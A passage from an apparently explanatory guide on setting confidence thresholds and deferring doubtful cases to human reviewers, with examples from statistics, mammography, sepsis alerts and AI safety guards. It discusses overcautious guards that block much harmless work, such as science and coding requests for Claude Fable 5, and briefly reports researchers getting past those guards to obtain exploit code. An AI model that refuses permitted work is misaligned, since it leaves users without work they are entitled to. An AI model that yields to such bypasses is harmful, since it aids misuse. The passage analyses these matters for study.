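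*Learn then Test* (2021) treats choosing a threshold as a series of statistical tests. For each threshold, the operator assumes that the error rate is above the limit, and rejects this assumption only if the probability of seeing so few errors would then be at most δ. In one version, fixed sequence testing, the operator orders the thresholds before seeing the labels, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. δ doesn't need to be divided by the number of thresholds, because the operator can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ.

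Any order fixed in advance is valid, but some orders certify more thresholds than others. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes starting at the safest threshold and working down. It also explains that the Bonferroni correction is wasteful here because the results for neighbouring thresholds come from the same calibration set and so depend strongly on each other. Like selection with guaranteed risk, this method gives a high-probability guarantee for new cases from the same distribution. The guarantee holds even if the error rate sometimes falls as the threshold loosens, as selective risk can.

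### A test on 400 letters

Suppose the insurer has labelled only 400 letters and wants 95% confidence that its selective risk is at most 5%. It writes down four thresholds, from strict to loose, before looking at the labels, and then applies fixed sequence testing.

| Threshold | Letters accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 240 | 5 | 2.1% | 4.3% | Pass |
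| 0.98 | 280 | 7 | 2.5% | 4.6% | Pass |
| 0.97 | 310 | 11 | 3.5% | 5.8% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.95 | 340 | 15 | 4.4% | 6.7% | Not tested |

The insurer gets a threshold of 0.98 and a coverage of 70%. If it had used the observed risk alone, it would have chosen a threshold of 0.95 and had a coverage of 85%. At this sample size, the guarantee means that clerks must handle 60 more letters.

The other high-probability methods do worse on these letters. With a Bonferroni correction for four thresholds, the bound at 0.99 rises to about 5.2%, so none of them passes. Selection with guaranteed risk would take nine steps, and the bound at 0.99 would be about 5.7%, so it could succeed only at a stricter threshold, if at all.

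With conformal risk control, the insurer can use the 0.95 threshold if it accepts wrong deliveries for up to 4% of all letters, because (15 + 1)/401 is 3.99%. At 85% coverage, this limit corresponds to a selective risk of about 4.7%. The insurer delivers more letters than with fixed sequence testing, but the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Certificates for small language models

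In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) measured how often a small calibration set can support such a guarantee. Shen asked eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The calibration sets had 200 questions each from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which is designed around common misconceptions.

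The procedure applied Platt scaling to the stated confidence, computed the exact bound for every distinct confidence level, and divided a δ of 5% by the number of levels. It then certified the loosest threshold whose bound met the limit. Using the same 200 questions to fit the Platt map and choose the threshold is valid, because a strictly increasing map doesn't change which cases each threshold accepts. Shen warns that this argument fails for isotonic regression, which merges scores according to the labels.

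With a limit of 20% errors, the procedure issued certificates for 3 of the 22 pairings of model and question set.

| Model and questions | Coverage on test questions | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, it issued no certificates, although the larger Qwen model got only about 8% of the science questions wrong. The calibration sample was too small. An operator who tests only one threshold, which accepts all 200 calibration questions, can certify a 10% limit with up to 12 errors. Correcting for 20 confidence levels, about the average in the study, reduces that to 8 errors, or 4%. A model with a true error rate of 8% would need roughly 1,800 accepted cases for an even chance of a certificate.

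More labels would not help all the models, because their stated confidence contained little information about errors. The AUROC was never above 0.66. On science questions, Gemma3-12B had an accuracy of 89.2% but an AUROC of only 0.509, close to guessing. Shen tested only stated confidence, in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so larger models or other kinds of score may do better.

A flaw in the labelled cases can also invalidate the result. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model.

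### Guarantees for a badly calibrated score

None of the three methods requires the score to be a true probability, because each only counts errors above a threshold.

Uddin and colleagues tested this in a routing system, where a small classifier decided from the input alone whether a simple decision tree could replace a model with 1,500 trees. The operator sets a tolerance for how much the simple model's error may exceed the larger model's, and a limit on the share of routed cases that exceed that tolerance. The tests used 35 datasets of 2,000 cases each, with about 300 cases per dataset for calibration. At one tolerance, recalibrating the router's score reduced its average ECE from 0.184 to 0.060, but coverage fell slightly, from 44.6% to 42.1%. A perfect router would have reached 74%. The main obstacle was that the router ranked cases poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

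Uddin and colleagues recommend recalibration anyway, because they expect it to make the chosen threshold vary less between samples. Any benefit presumably comes from recalibration maps that merge or reorder some scores.

Their results also show how easily operators can misread a guarantee. The method was allowed a 10% chance of failure, but with a limit of 10%, 7 of the 34 thresholds it issued (21%) went over the limit. With a limit of 5%, 36% did. Uddin and colleagues attribute this to small accepted samples and borderline cases. Part of the explanation is that the allowed 10% chance of failure applies to all attempts, including those that end without a threshold. The researchers made 210 attempts at the 10% limit, so the 7 failures were about 3% of attempts. An operator that has just received a threshold therefore can't conclude that it has a 90% chance of staying within the limit.

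Uddin and colleagues' search procedure is a further reason for caution. It starts with the loosest threshold, moves past any that fail, and accepts the first that passes. They justify this as fixed sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure. A search that continues until a threshold passes needs a correction for the number of attempts, and theirs has none.

### When new cases differ from old ones

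All these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Suppose five sixths of the insurer's accepted letters are typed, with an error rate of 1%, and one sixth are handwritten, with an error rate of 7%. The selective risk is 2%. If the insurer takes over a company with older customers, and half of its accepted letters are now handwritten, the risk doubles to 4%, even though the model, the score and the threshold are the same. The calculation behind the guarantee was correct for the old letters.

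In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues studied how such changes affect confidence scores. They found that temperature scaling fitted on ordinary data worked well on similar data, but calibration got worse as the test data differed more from the ordinary data.

Thresholds can also fail to carry over from one set of questions to another. When Shen applied thresholds chosen on science questions to the misconception questions, all five models exceeded the 20% limit on errors among delivered answers, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B delivered 96% of its answers, and about half of them were wrong. Fitting a separate temperature for each set of questions brought Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points over the limit to 0.9, but cut the share of answers it delivered from 99% to 35%. It did not help Llama-3.1-8B, whose confidence barely distinguished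 right answers from wrong ones.

#### Coverage can collapse

A threshold can also become much too strict on new cases. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single request, a conversation or a log of an AI system's actions. They used held-out cases of the same kind to choose a confidence threshold at which the guard would decide at least 80% of the cases by itself. They then applied the same threshold to three new benchmarks.

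| Benchmark | Coverage without calibration training | Coverage with it | F1 on accepted cases without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 73.3% | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 78.4% | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 75.9% | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Without calibration training, the guard's accepted decisions were good, but it accepted far fewer than planned. On the first benchmark, an operator with 10,000 cases a day and enough reviewers for 2,000 would have had about 6,600 to review. The guard's higher F1 scores do not mean that it ranked cases better, because it accepted fewer of them.

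The calibration method adds a penalty during training, so an operator can't use it on a rented guard. Pham and colleagues also tried corrections that don't change the guard's weights. On ATBench, ordinary temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 26.4% to 22.4%, and a helper model that predicts a suitable temperature reduced it to 9.1%, compared with 7.9% for the calibration training. Pham and colleagues didn't report how these corrections affected coverage.

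#### Ranking can survive when calibration does not

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) built predictors that estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. They designed these for services whose privacy rules forbid staff to read users' requests, so nobody can label new cases. They held out each of 13 safety and security datasets in turn and trained the predictors on the other 12.

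Across 15 pairings of predictor and guard, raw scores with no calibration map had AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.78 on the held-out data. A fine-tuned Phi-4 model scoring the verdicts of GPT-OSS-Safeguard had both the best AUROC (0.78) and the best ECE (0.206). The stronger predictors' scores were therefore still useful for ranking verdicts by how doubtful they were, but the predicted probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average.

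A shift can make errors more common at every confidence level without changing how the levels rank. If the insurer's error rates doubled in all three score bands, the highest band would still be the safest, but its error rate would be 4% instead of 2%. An old threshold can therefore become unsafe even when the scores still rank cases well. Good ranking means a better threshold probably exists, but the operator needs labels to find it.

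Faulkner and colleagues report that the best predictors could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of a guard's verdicts, with 15% of the kept verdicts wrong. They found these thresholds using the labels of the held-out data, so an operator without such labels could not have chosen the same ones. They advise against reading the scores as estimates of accuracy and recommend choosing operating points from tested ranking or risk-coverage results.

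### What an operator can do about shift

The insurer could set a separate threshold for each group of cases, such as typed and handwritten letters. It could then be stricter with handwriting, and a change in the mix would no longer alter the risk within each group. This needs more labels. To show an error rate below 1% in each of six groups, the insurer needs 299 accepted letters per group, all correct, or 1,794 in total. If it wants 95% confidence in all six results at once, it needs 477 per group, or 2,862 in total. The choice of groups also matters. In Shen's tests, grouping by task alone hardly helped, with an average ECE of 0.155 compared with 0.157 for a single temperature for everything. Using a separate temperature for each pairing of model and task reduced it to 0.072.

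If the insurer knows how the mix has changed, it can reweight the old labelled cases. Weighted conformal methods give each calibration case a weight equal to the frequency of its type among new cases divided by the frequency among old ones. In the example above, handwritten letters rose from one sixth to one half of the accepted letters, so each gets a weight of 3, and typed letters fell from five sixths to one half, so each gets a weight of 0.6. The weighted error rate is 4%, which is the correct rate for the new mix.

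Reweighting makes the sample less informative. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 300 accepted letters, 50 of them handwritten, this gives about 167. The method also assumes that the model makes errors on handwritten letters as often as before. It can't correct for a kind of complaint that was absent from the old letters, because no weight can increase a count of zero. Uddin and colleagues add that operators usually have to estimate the weights, which introduces more uncertainty.

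Adaptive methods change the threshold continuously. A simple rule for a confidence threshold t is

new t = t + γ × (e − limit)

Here e is 1 if the system delivered a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a limit of 4% and γ = 0.001, each wrong delivery raises the threshold by 0.00096, and every other letter lowers it by 0.00004. These changes cancel out when one letter in 25 is a wrong delivery. The method needs no assumption about the new letters, because if errors continue, the threshold eventually passes 1 and the system defers every letter.

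The guarantee covers only the long run. If a quiet period has lowered the threshold to 0.90 and a sudden change then requires 0.98, the system will deliver more than 80 wrong answers before the threshold reaches that level. The insurer also has to find out soon after delivery whether each answer was right. If clerks check only a random sample, the insurer can apply the rule to that sample, but the threshold will adjust more slowly.

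The most direct remedy is to label recent cases and choose the threshold again. At 4 euros per review, labelling 299 accepted letters costs about 1,200 euros. The labelled cases must include a random sample of delivered letters, because the deferred letters that clerks read anyway have lower scores and can't be used to estimate how often the system delivers errors. The insurer has to decide how far back the sample should go. At 100 labels a week, a sample of 300 covers three weeks, so for most of the three weeks after a sudden change it will still include letters from before the change. A one-week sample is more current, but even with no errors in 100 letters, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3%.

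Errors also accumulate over repeated tests. If the insurer renews its certificate every week, with a chance of up to 5% of a wrong result each time, it should expect up to 2.6 wrong certificates a year.

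## Does sending doubtful cases to people work?

The insurer's cost table assumed that clerks correct every wrongly sorted letter they receive. At the 0.99 threshold, they receive 4,000 letters a day, 680 of them wrongly sorted. If clerks miss 10% of these errors, 68 misdirected letters go out in addition to the 120 that the system sends without review. The daily cost then rises from 23,200 to 27,280 euros. Reviewing a wrongly sorted letter saves 54 euros on average instead of 60, so the break-even error probability under the cost rule rises from 6.7% to 7.4%. Clerks can also introduce errors into letters that the model sorted correctly. If they do this to 1% of the other 3,320, that adds 33 errors and about 2,000 euros a day.

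Deferral works only if people do better than the model on the deferred cases, have enough time to read them, and do not simply copy the model's answer. Much of the evidence on these conditions comes from hospitals.

### Deferring only where clinicians do better

A low confidence score means that the model may be wrong, but a person may find the same case just as hard. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built a system called CoDoC that compares how likely the model and the clinicians are to be right, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC works with a medical-imaging model that the hospital can't change, and it uses only that model's score. To fit CoDoC, the researchers need the model's score for each past case, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient had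 the disease.

The imaging model has a threshold above which it reports disease. For patients with the disease and patients without it, CoDoC estimates how often clinicians said yes and no at each score. It then works out what deferral would gain. Above the threshold, where the model would report disease, the gain is

(1 − λ) × healthy patients cleared by clinicians − λ × diseased patients missed by clinicians

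The first number is a share of all healthy patients, and the second is a share of all diseased patients. The weight λ sets how much sensitivity (the share of diseased patients found) matters relative to specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). Below the threshold, deferring to clinicians catches the diseased patients they would find but adds false positives for the healthy patients they would wrongly flag. CoDoC defers wherever the gain outweighs the loss under this weighting.

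Suppose that, in one range of scores above the threshold, clinicians would clear 3.5% of all healthy patients and miss 2% of all patients with cancer. With λ = 0.5, the gain from deferring is 0.75 percentage points, so CoDoC defers to the clinicians. With λ = 0.8, the gain is −0.9 percentage points, so CoDoC keeps the model's answer.

When there are few past cases for fitting, many different deferral ranges look equally good, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to choose between them. Smoothing beat a plain search for the best thresholds when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases, but made almost no difference with large datasets.

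#### Results for breast cancer and tuberculosis

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
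| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

Sending only doubtful cases to double reading cut the readers' work by two thirds and found about as many cancers as double reading every case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the reduction is about a fifth when calculated from the rounded specificities in their table. They also describe sending doubtful cases to one reader as more accurate than double reading, but that version found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Their test for "non-inferiority" allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points.

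For tuberculosis, the researchers used five commercial models and chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half of them for fitting. Deferring to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the models. Those three already had at least slightly higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologists, so people who are worse on average can still be better than the models on some cases.

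Deferral brought no significant improvement for the two strongest models. The researchers then let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases, which should make any method look better than it is, but deferral still hardly helped. No rule based only on those models' scores could have picked out a useful set of cases for the radiologists.

The insurer can run the same comparison before it hires anyone. For each past letter, it needs the model's score, a clerk's independent decision and the correct category from a third source, such as a senior clerk who knows how the case ended. If the insurer treats the first clerk's decision as the correct answer, clerks will appear to be right every time. Dvijotham and colleagues avoided this problem by using biopsies and laboratory tests.

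The evaluation was retrospective. The clinicians had read every case in the ordinary mix, without AI and without knowing which ones CoDoC would later defer to a clinician. In real use, they would get a set of harder cases and know that CoDoC had deferred them. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, calls the medical settings hypothetical.

### What prospective trials found

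Later trials have used AI scores to decide how many people read a mammogram, though none tested CoDoC. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. For about half of the women, a commercial model scored the mammograms from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The other women had ordinary double reading.

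The MASAI trial counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that readers missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the AI-supported method was not worse. Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* reports sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity of 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence for using a score to decide where a second reader is needed. But a person still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show whether low-risk ones could go unread.

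Institut national du cancer, the French cancer agency, describes a Spanish trial of 31,301 women screened for breast cancer between 2022 and 2024 that compared standard double reading with partly automated triage. The triage system treated low-risk exams as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists read about a third of the exams. The system found 15% more cancers and called back nearly 15% more women for further tests. Because the radiologists had AI support on the exams they read, it is unclear from the trial how much of the improvement came from deferral.

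Other programmes had fewer recalls. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* summarises results from Denmark, where AI-assisted reading cut recalls by 20.5% and reading workload by 33.5% while finding one more cancer per 1,000 women. It attributes such differences to the tool and to its place in the screening process. An operator therefore can't use the Spanish or Danish figures to predict how its own system will perform.

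### Sepsis alerts and a weak ranking

An alert is also a form of deferral, because it refers a patient flagged by the model to a clinician. Epic, which supplies hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs. Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

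The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 stays (7%). The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was only 33%. Clinicians would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports that the number would be 109 if they re-evaluated the patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours.

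In addition, the clinicians already knew about many of the detected cases. Only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

#### Why no threshold would have helped

The model ranked patients poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63. The strict and loose rows below show estimates for other thresholds, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The same assumption predicts a sensitivity of 32% at the Michigan false-alarm rate, close to the observed 33%.

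| Threshold | Sepsis cases caught | Stays with an alert | Patients to evaluate per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| 6, as observed | 33% | 18% | 8 |
| Loose | 80% | 66% | 12 |
| None, check everyone | 100% | 100% | 15 |

A strict threshold misses nearly nine in ten cases and hardly improves the quality of the alerts, while a loose one catches most cases but sends clinicians to two thirds of all patients. With a score whose AUROC is 0.90, the hospital could catch 80% of cases with alerts in about 21% of stays, or four patients flagged for each case caught. The weaker score can't match this at any threshold, because too many patients without sepsis score higher than patients with it.

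Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, considered this definition of little clinical use, though he did not accuse Epic of an error in its analysis.

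A later study supports his concern. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before septic patients had received tests or treatment. A model can score well by detecting that a doctor has ordered antibiotics, but an alert based on that order gives the doctor no new information. The insurer would have a similar problem if its model used a field in which clerks had already typed "possible complaint".

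#### What became of the model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the original. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, but more than 100 still used the original.

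The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more cases using Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had many more alerts using Michigan's. Even with suitable thresholds, clinicians would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. Up to 30% of septic patients had no usable score before sepsis began, because the model needs a blood count to work reliably in the first hour.

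The researchers warn that alerts may have prompted clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. This could make the model look more accurate than it is, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the new version. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Alerts that nobody answers

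Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to ignore or dismiss alerts after receiving too many, especially false ones. Wong and colleagues' 2021 figures show a heavy load of alerts, but not how many clinicians ignored. Aquino describes a hospital that uses Epic's model with a threshold of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. A pop-up asks the clinician to open a set of sepsis orders or explain why they are not needed. In CAP Today, a doctor there estimated that staff responded to 50 to 60% of alerts within 30 minutes. He thought this was too low and blamed it partly on staff turnover at a teaching hospital.

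An unanswered alert protects the patient no better than a missed case. If clinicians at Michigan had responded in time to 55% of the alerts for real sepsis, the system's effective sensitivity would have been about 18% instead of 33%. An operator should therefore log how many cases the system defers to reviewers, when a reviewer opens each one, and what the reviewer decides.

Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts for the same patient. In a simulation at the four health systems, silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

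### Reviewers who follow the machine

People over-rely on a machine when they accept a wrong answer from it that they would have rejected on their own. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, warns that showing AI results directly can bias radiologists without their noticing. It adds that senior radiologists may instead favour their own judgment, so the AI results can also have too little influence.

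Average accuracy is a poor test of over-reliance. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised simulation, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without one. Despite this clear benefit, some doctors may have followed wrong suggestions, which researchers can detect only by looking separately at the cases where the assistant was wrong.

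Suppose the insurer's clerks sort 90% of the deferred letters correctly when they can't see the model's category. When they can see it, they correctly sort 99% of the letters the model got right, but only half of those it got wrong.

| Deferred letters | Clerks' errors without the model's category | Clerks' errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3,320 sorted correctly by the model | 332 | 33 |
| 680 sorted wrongly by the model | 68 | 340 |
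| Total | 400 | 373 |

Showing clerks the category slightly reduces the total number of errors, so a manager who looks only at the total would approve. But the clerks now catch half of the model's errors instead of 90%, so they protect the insurer less when the model gets worse. If a new kind of letter doubled the model's errors in this group to 1,360, clerks who saw the category would make about 706 errors, while clerks who didn't see it would still make 400.

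The insurer can ask clerks to choose a category before showing them the model's choice. This is harder with drafted replies, because a clerk who writes their own reply first saves no time. Instead, the insurer can plant known errors in drafts, such as a wrong amount, and count how many the clerks correct before any reply is sent. If they correct 90 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Mammography trials can't replace this test, because reading a scan is very different from checking a fluent letter.

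### When the queue grows

Suppose the insurer's clerks can review 3,000 letters a day. The 0.99 threshold sends them 4,000, so the backlog grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 30,000 after 30 days. If clerks read letters in order of arrival, a letter that arrives then waits ten days. For most of the customers affected, the wait is unnecessary, because the model had already sorted 83% of the deferred letters correctly.

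The table compares three ways to stop the growth. It again assumes that clerks correct every error they see and that errors are spread evenly within the middle score band.

| Remedy | Reviews a day | Errors delivered | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosen the threshold to 0.95 | 1,500 | 370 | €28,200 |
| Review the 3,000 letters with the lowest scores | 3,000 | 220 | €25,200 |
| Hire clerks for 1,000 more reviews | 4,000 | 120 | €23,200 |

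Lowering the threshold to 0.95 leaves half of the clerks' time unused. Reviewing the 3,000 lowest-scoring letters requires a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99, which works only if the scores are fine-grained enough to separate those letters from the rest. Hiring more clerks is the cheapest option, but recruitment and training take time. Until the new clerks start, the insurer can deliver the 1,000 highest-scoring letters that it would otherwise defer, at an expected extra cost of 2,000 euros a day.

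If the 0.99 threshold stays in place, reading the lowest-scoring letters first means the most doubtful ones are reviewed quickly, but 1,000 others a day are still never read or delivered. A time limit would release them, but customers would then get unreviewed answers late instead of at once.

The insurer could also ask its clerks to read all 4,000 letters in the time it takes to read the 3,000 lowest-scoring ones. If they normally miss 10% of errors, they catch 522 of the 580 in those 3,000. All 4,000 letters contain 680 errors, so the clerks would catch fewer than 522 if hurrying made them miss more than 23%. The insurer can measure what share of errors they miss when hurrying by planting errors in the letters.

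The remedies in the table clear letters that are already waiting only if the clerks have time to spare. At the 0.95 threshold, the clerks could clear 1,500 old letters a day and finish a backlog of 30,000 in 20 days. The insurer could then tighten the threshold until the clerks are almost fully occupied. They still need some spare time because the number of letters varies from day to day. If they can read exactly 3,000 letters a day and the system sends them 3,000 on average, they can't use idle time on a quiet day to read the extra letters that arrive the next day.

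The number of reviewers can also fall suddenly, as it did at YouTube in 2020. An insurer should decide in advance which letters it will deliver without review if half its clerks are away, and which must wait for a person however long the queue is.

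## What happens when a threshold is too strict or too loose?

The insurer can compare thresholds because its clerks checked every letter from one day. A company with millions of users has no such record, and it may learn that a threshold was wrong only from complaints, appeals or a government order. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and YouTube have each tightened or loosened their checks since 2020 and published some figures on the results.

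### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and described it as more capable than any model it had made generally available. Its guards screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a guard flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the system switches to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.

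Anthropic deliberately set the guards to stop many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it was much larger than at any earlier launch. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so fewer harmful ones get through. In biology, the margin covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise guard would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

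According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the guards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers reported rates of 8%, 35% and nearly 100%. The figures are compatible because the testers counted test questions, many of them about science or security, while Anthropic counted ordinary sessions. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions are about biology, and all of those fall back but no others do. The average is 5%, but a biologist never gets an answer from Fable 5. Anthropic's figure also isn't a false-positive rate, since some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful.

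#### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the guards. The researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

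Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous. This is the judgement of the company whose model was suspended, although it reports that government testers also found the guards extraordinarily strong.

A wide margin makes such disputes more likely. If a guard blocks many harmless requests, anyone who gets one of them through has technically bypassed it, and an outsider may not be able to tell this from a dangerous failure. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since proposed scoring each bypass on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find it.

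The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new guard. The guard blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not publish the size of that increase, so readers can't judge how much the guard disrupts other users in exchange for blocking this one technique.

#### Retraining and moving the threshold

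In August, Anthropic updated the biology guard, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. A looser threshold alone could have produced the same reduction. The table compares loosening the threshold with retraining for a hypothetical guard, assuming that its scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width.

| Guard | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests caught |
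|---|---|---|
| Old guard, strict threshold | 63% | 99% |
| Old guard, looser threshold | 9% | 75% |
| Retrained guard | 9% | 99% |

Both changes cut false positives by 85%, but doing so with the old guard means missing a quarter of the harmful requests instead of 1%. The retrained guard avoids this increase in misses because it separates harmful from harmless requests better, with an AUROC of 0.995 instead of 0.92.

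Anthropic did retrain its guard. It rewrote the rules that define allowed and forbidden content, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses. It then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and made new training data from the rules. The errors therefore fell at least partly because the guard became better at distinguishing harmless requests from risky ones. But Anthropic also chose to allow requests it had once blocked on purpose. It checked that the new guard still generally flags harmful and dual-use research (work that could help or harm). However, it published no miss rates from before and after, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 85% came from better separation of harmless and risky requests.

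People who ask about lab results or symptoms now see far fewer fallbacks, but virologists, toxicologists and drug developers still can't use Fable 5 for their professional work. A fallback is also less of a drawback than it was in June, because flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, a better model than Opus 4.8.

### What the fallback did to benchmark scores

When Fable 5 refused a question and Opus 4.8 answered it instead, outside testers had to decide whether to count the answer as Fable 5's. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored the model both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The gap between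 the two scores means Opus 4.8 correctly answered roughly 38% of the questions.

Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its tasks involved the guarded subjects. An operator who read only that index would not have known that, without a fallback, the model was almost unusable for science questions.

The higher GPQA score reflects what a user of Anthropic's apps would get, and the lower one reflects what a developer without a fallback would get. Neither score measures the underlying model. Both also depend on the guards as they were in June 2026, and Anthropic can change the results at any time by retuning them. Before buying, an operator should therefore test its own cases with the fallback settings it will use, and repeat the test whenever the guards change.

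On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. The two models are hard to compare from these results because the guards did not pick the tasks at random, so part of the gap may come from the tasks themselves.

### Codex and the rerouted programmers

OpenAI had a similar problem four months earlier with Codex, its coding assistant. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) describes the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Guards checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published the same day, OpenAI warned that security professionals might be affected while it calibrated the guards.

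A week later, a paying user wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. Verification did not prevent this from happening again.

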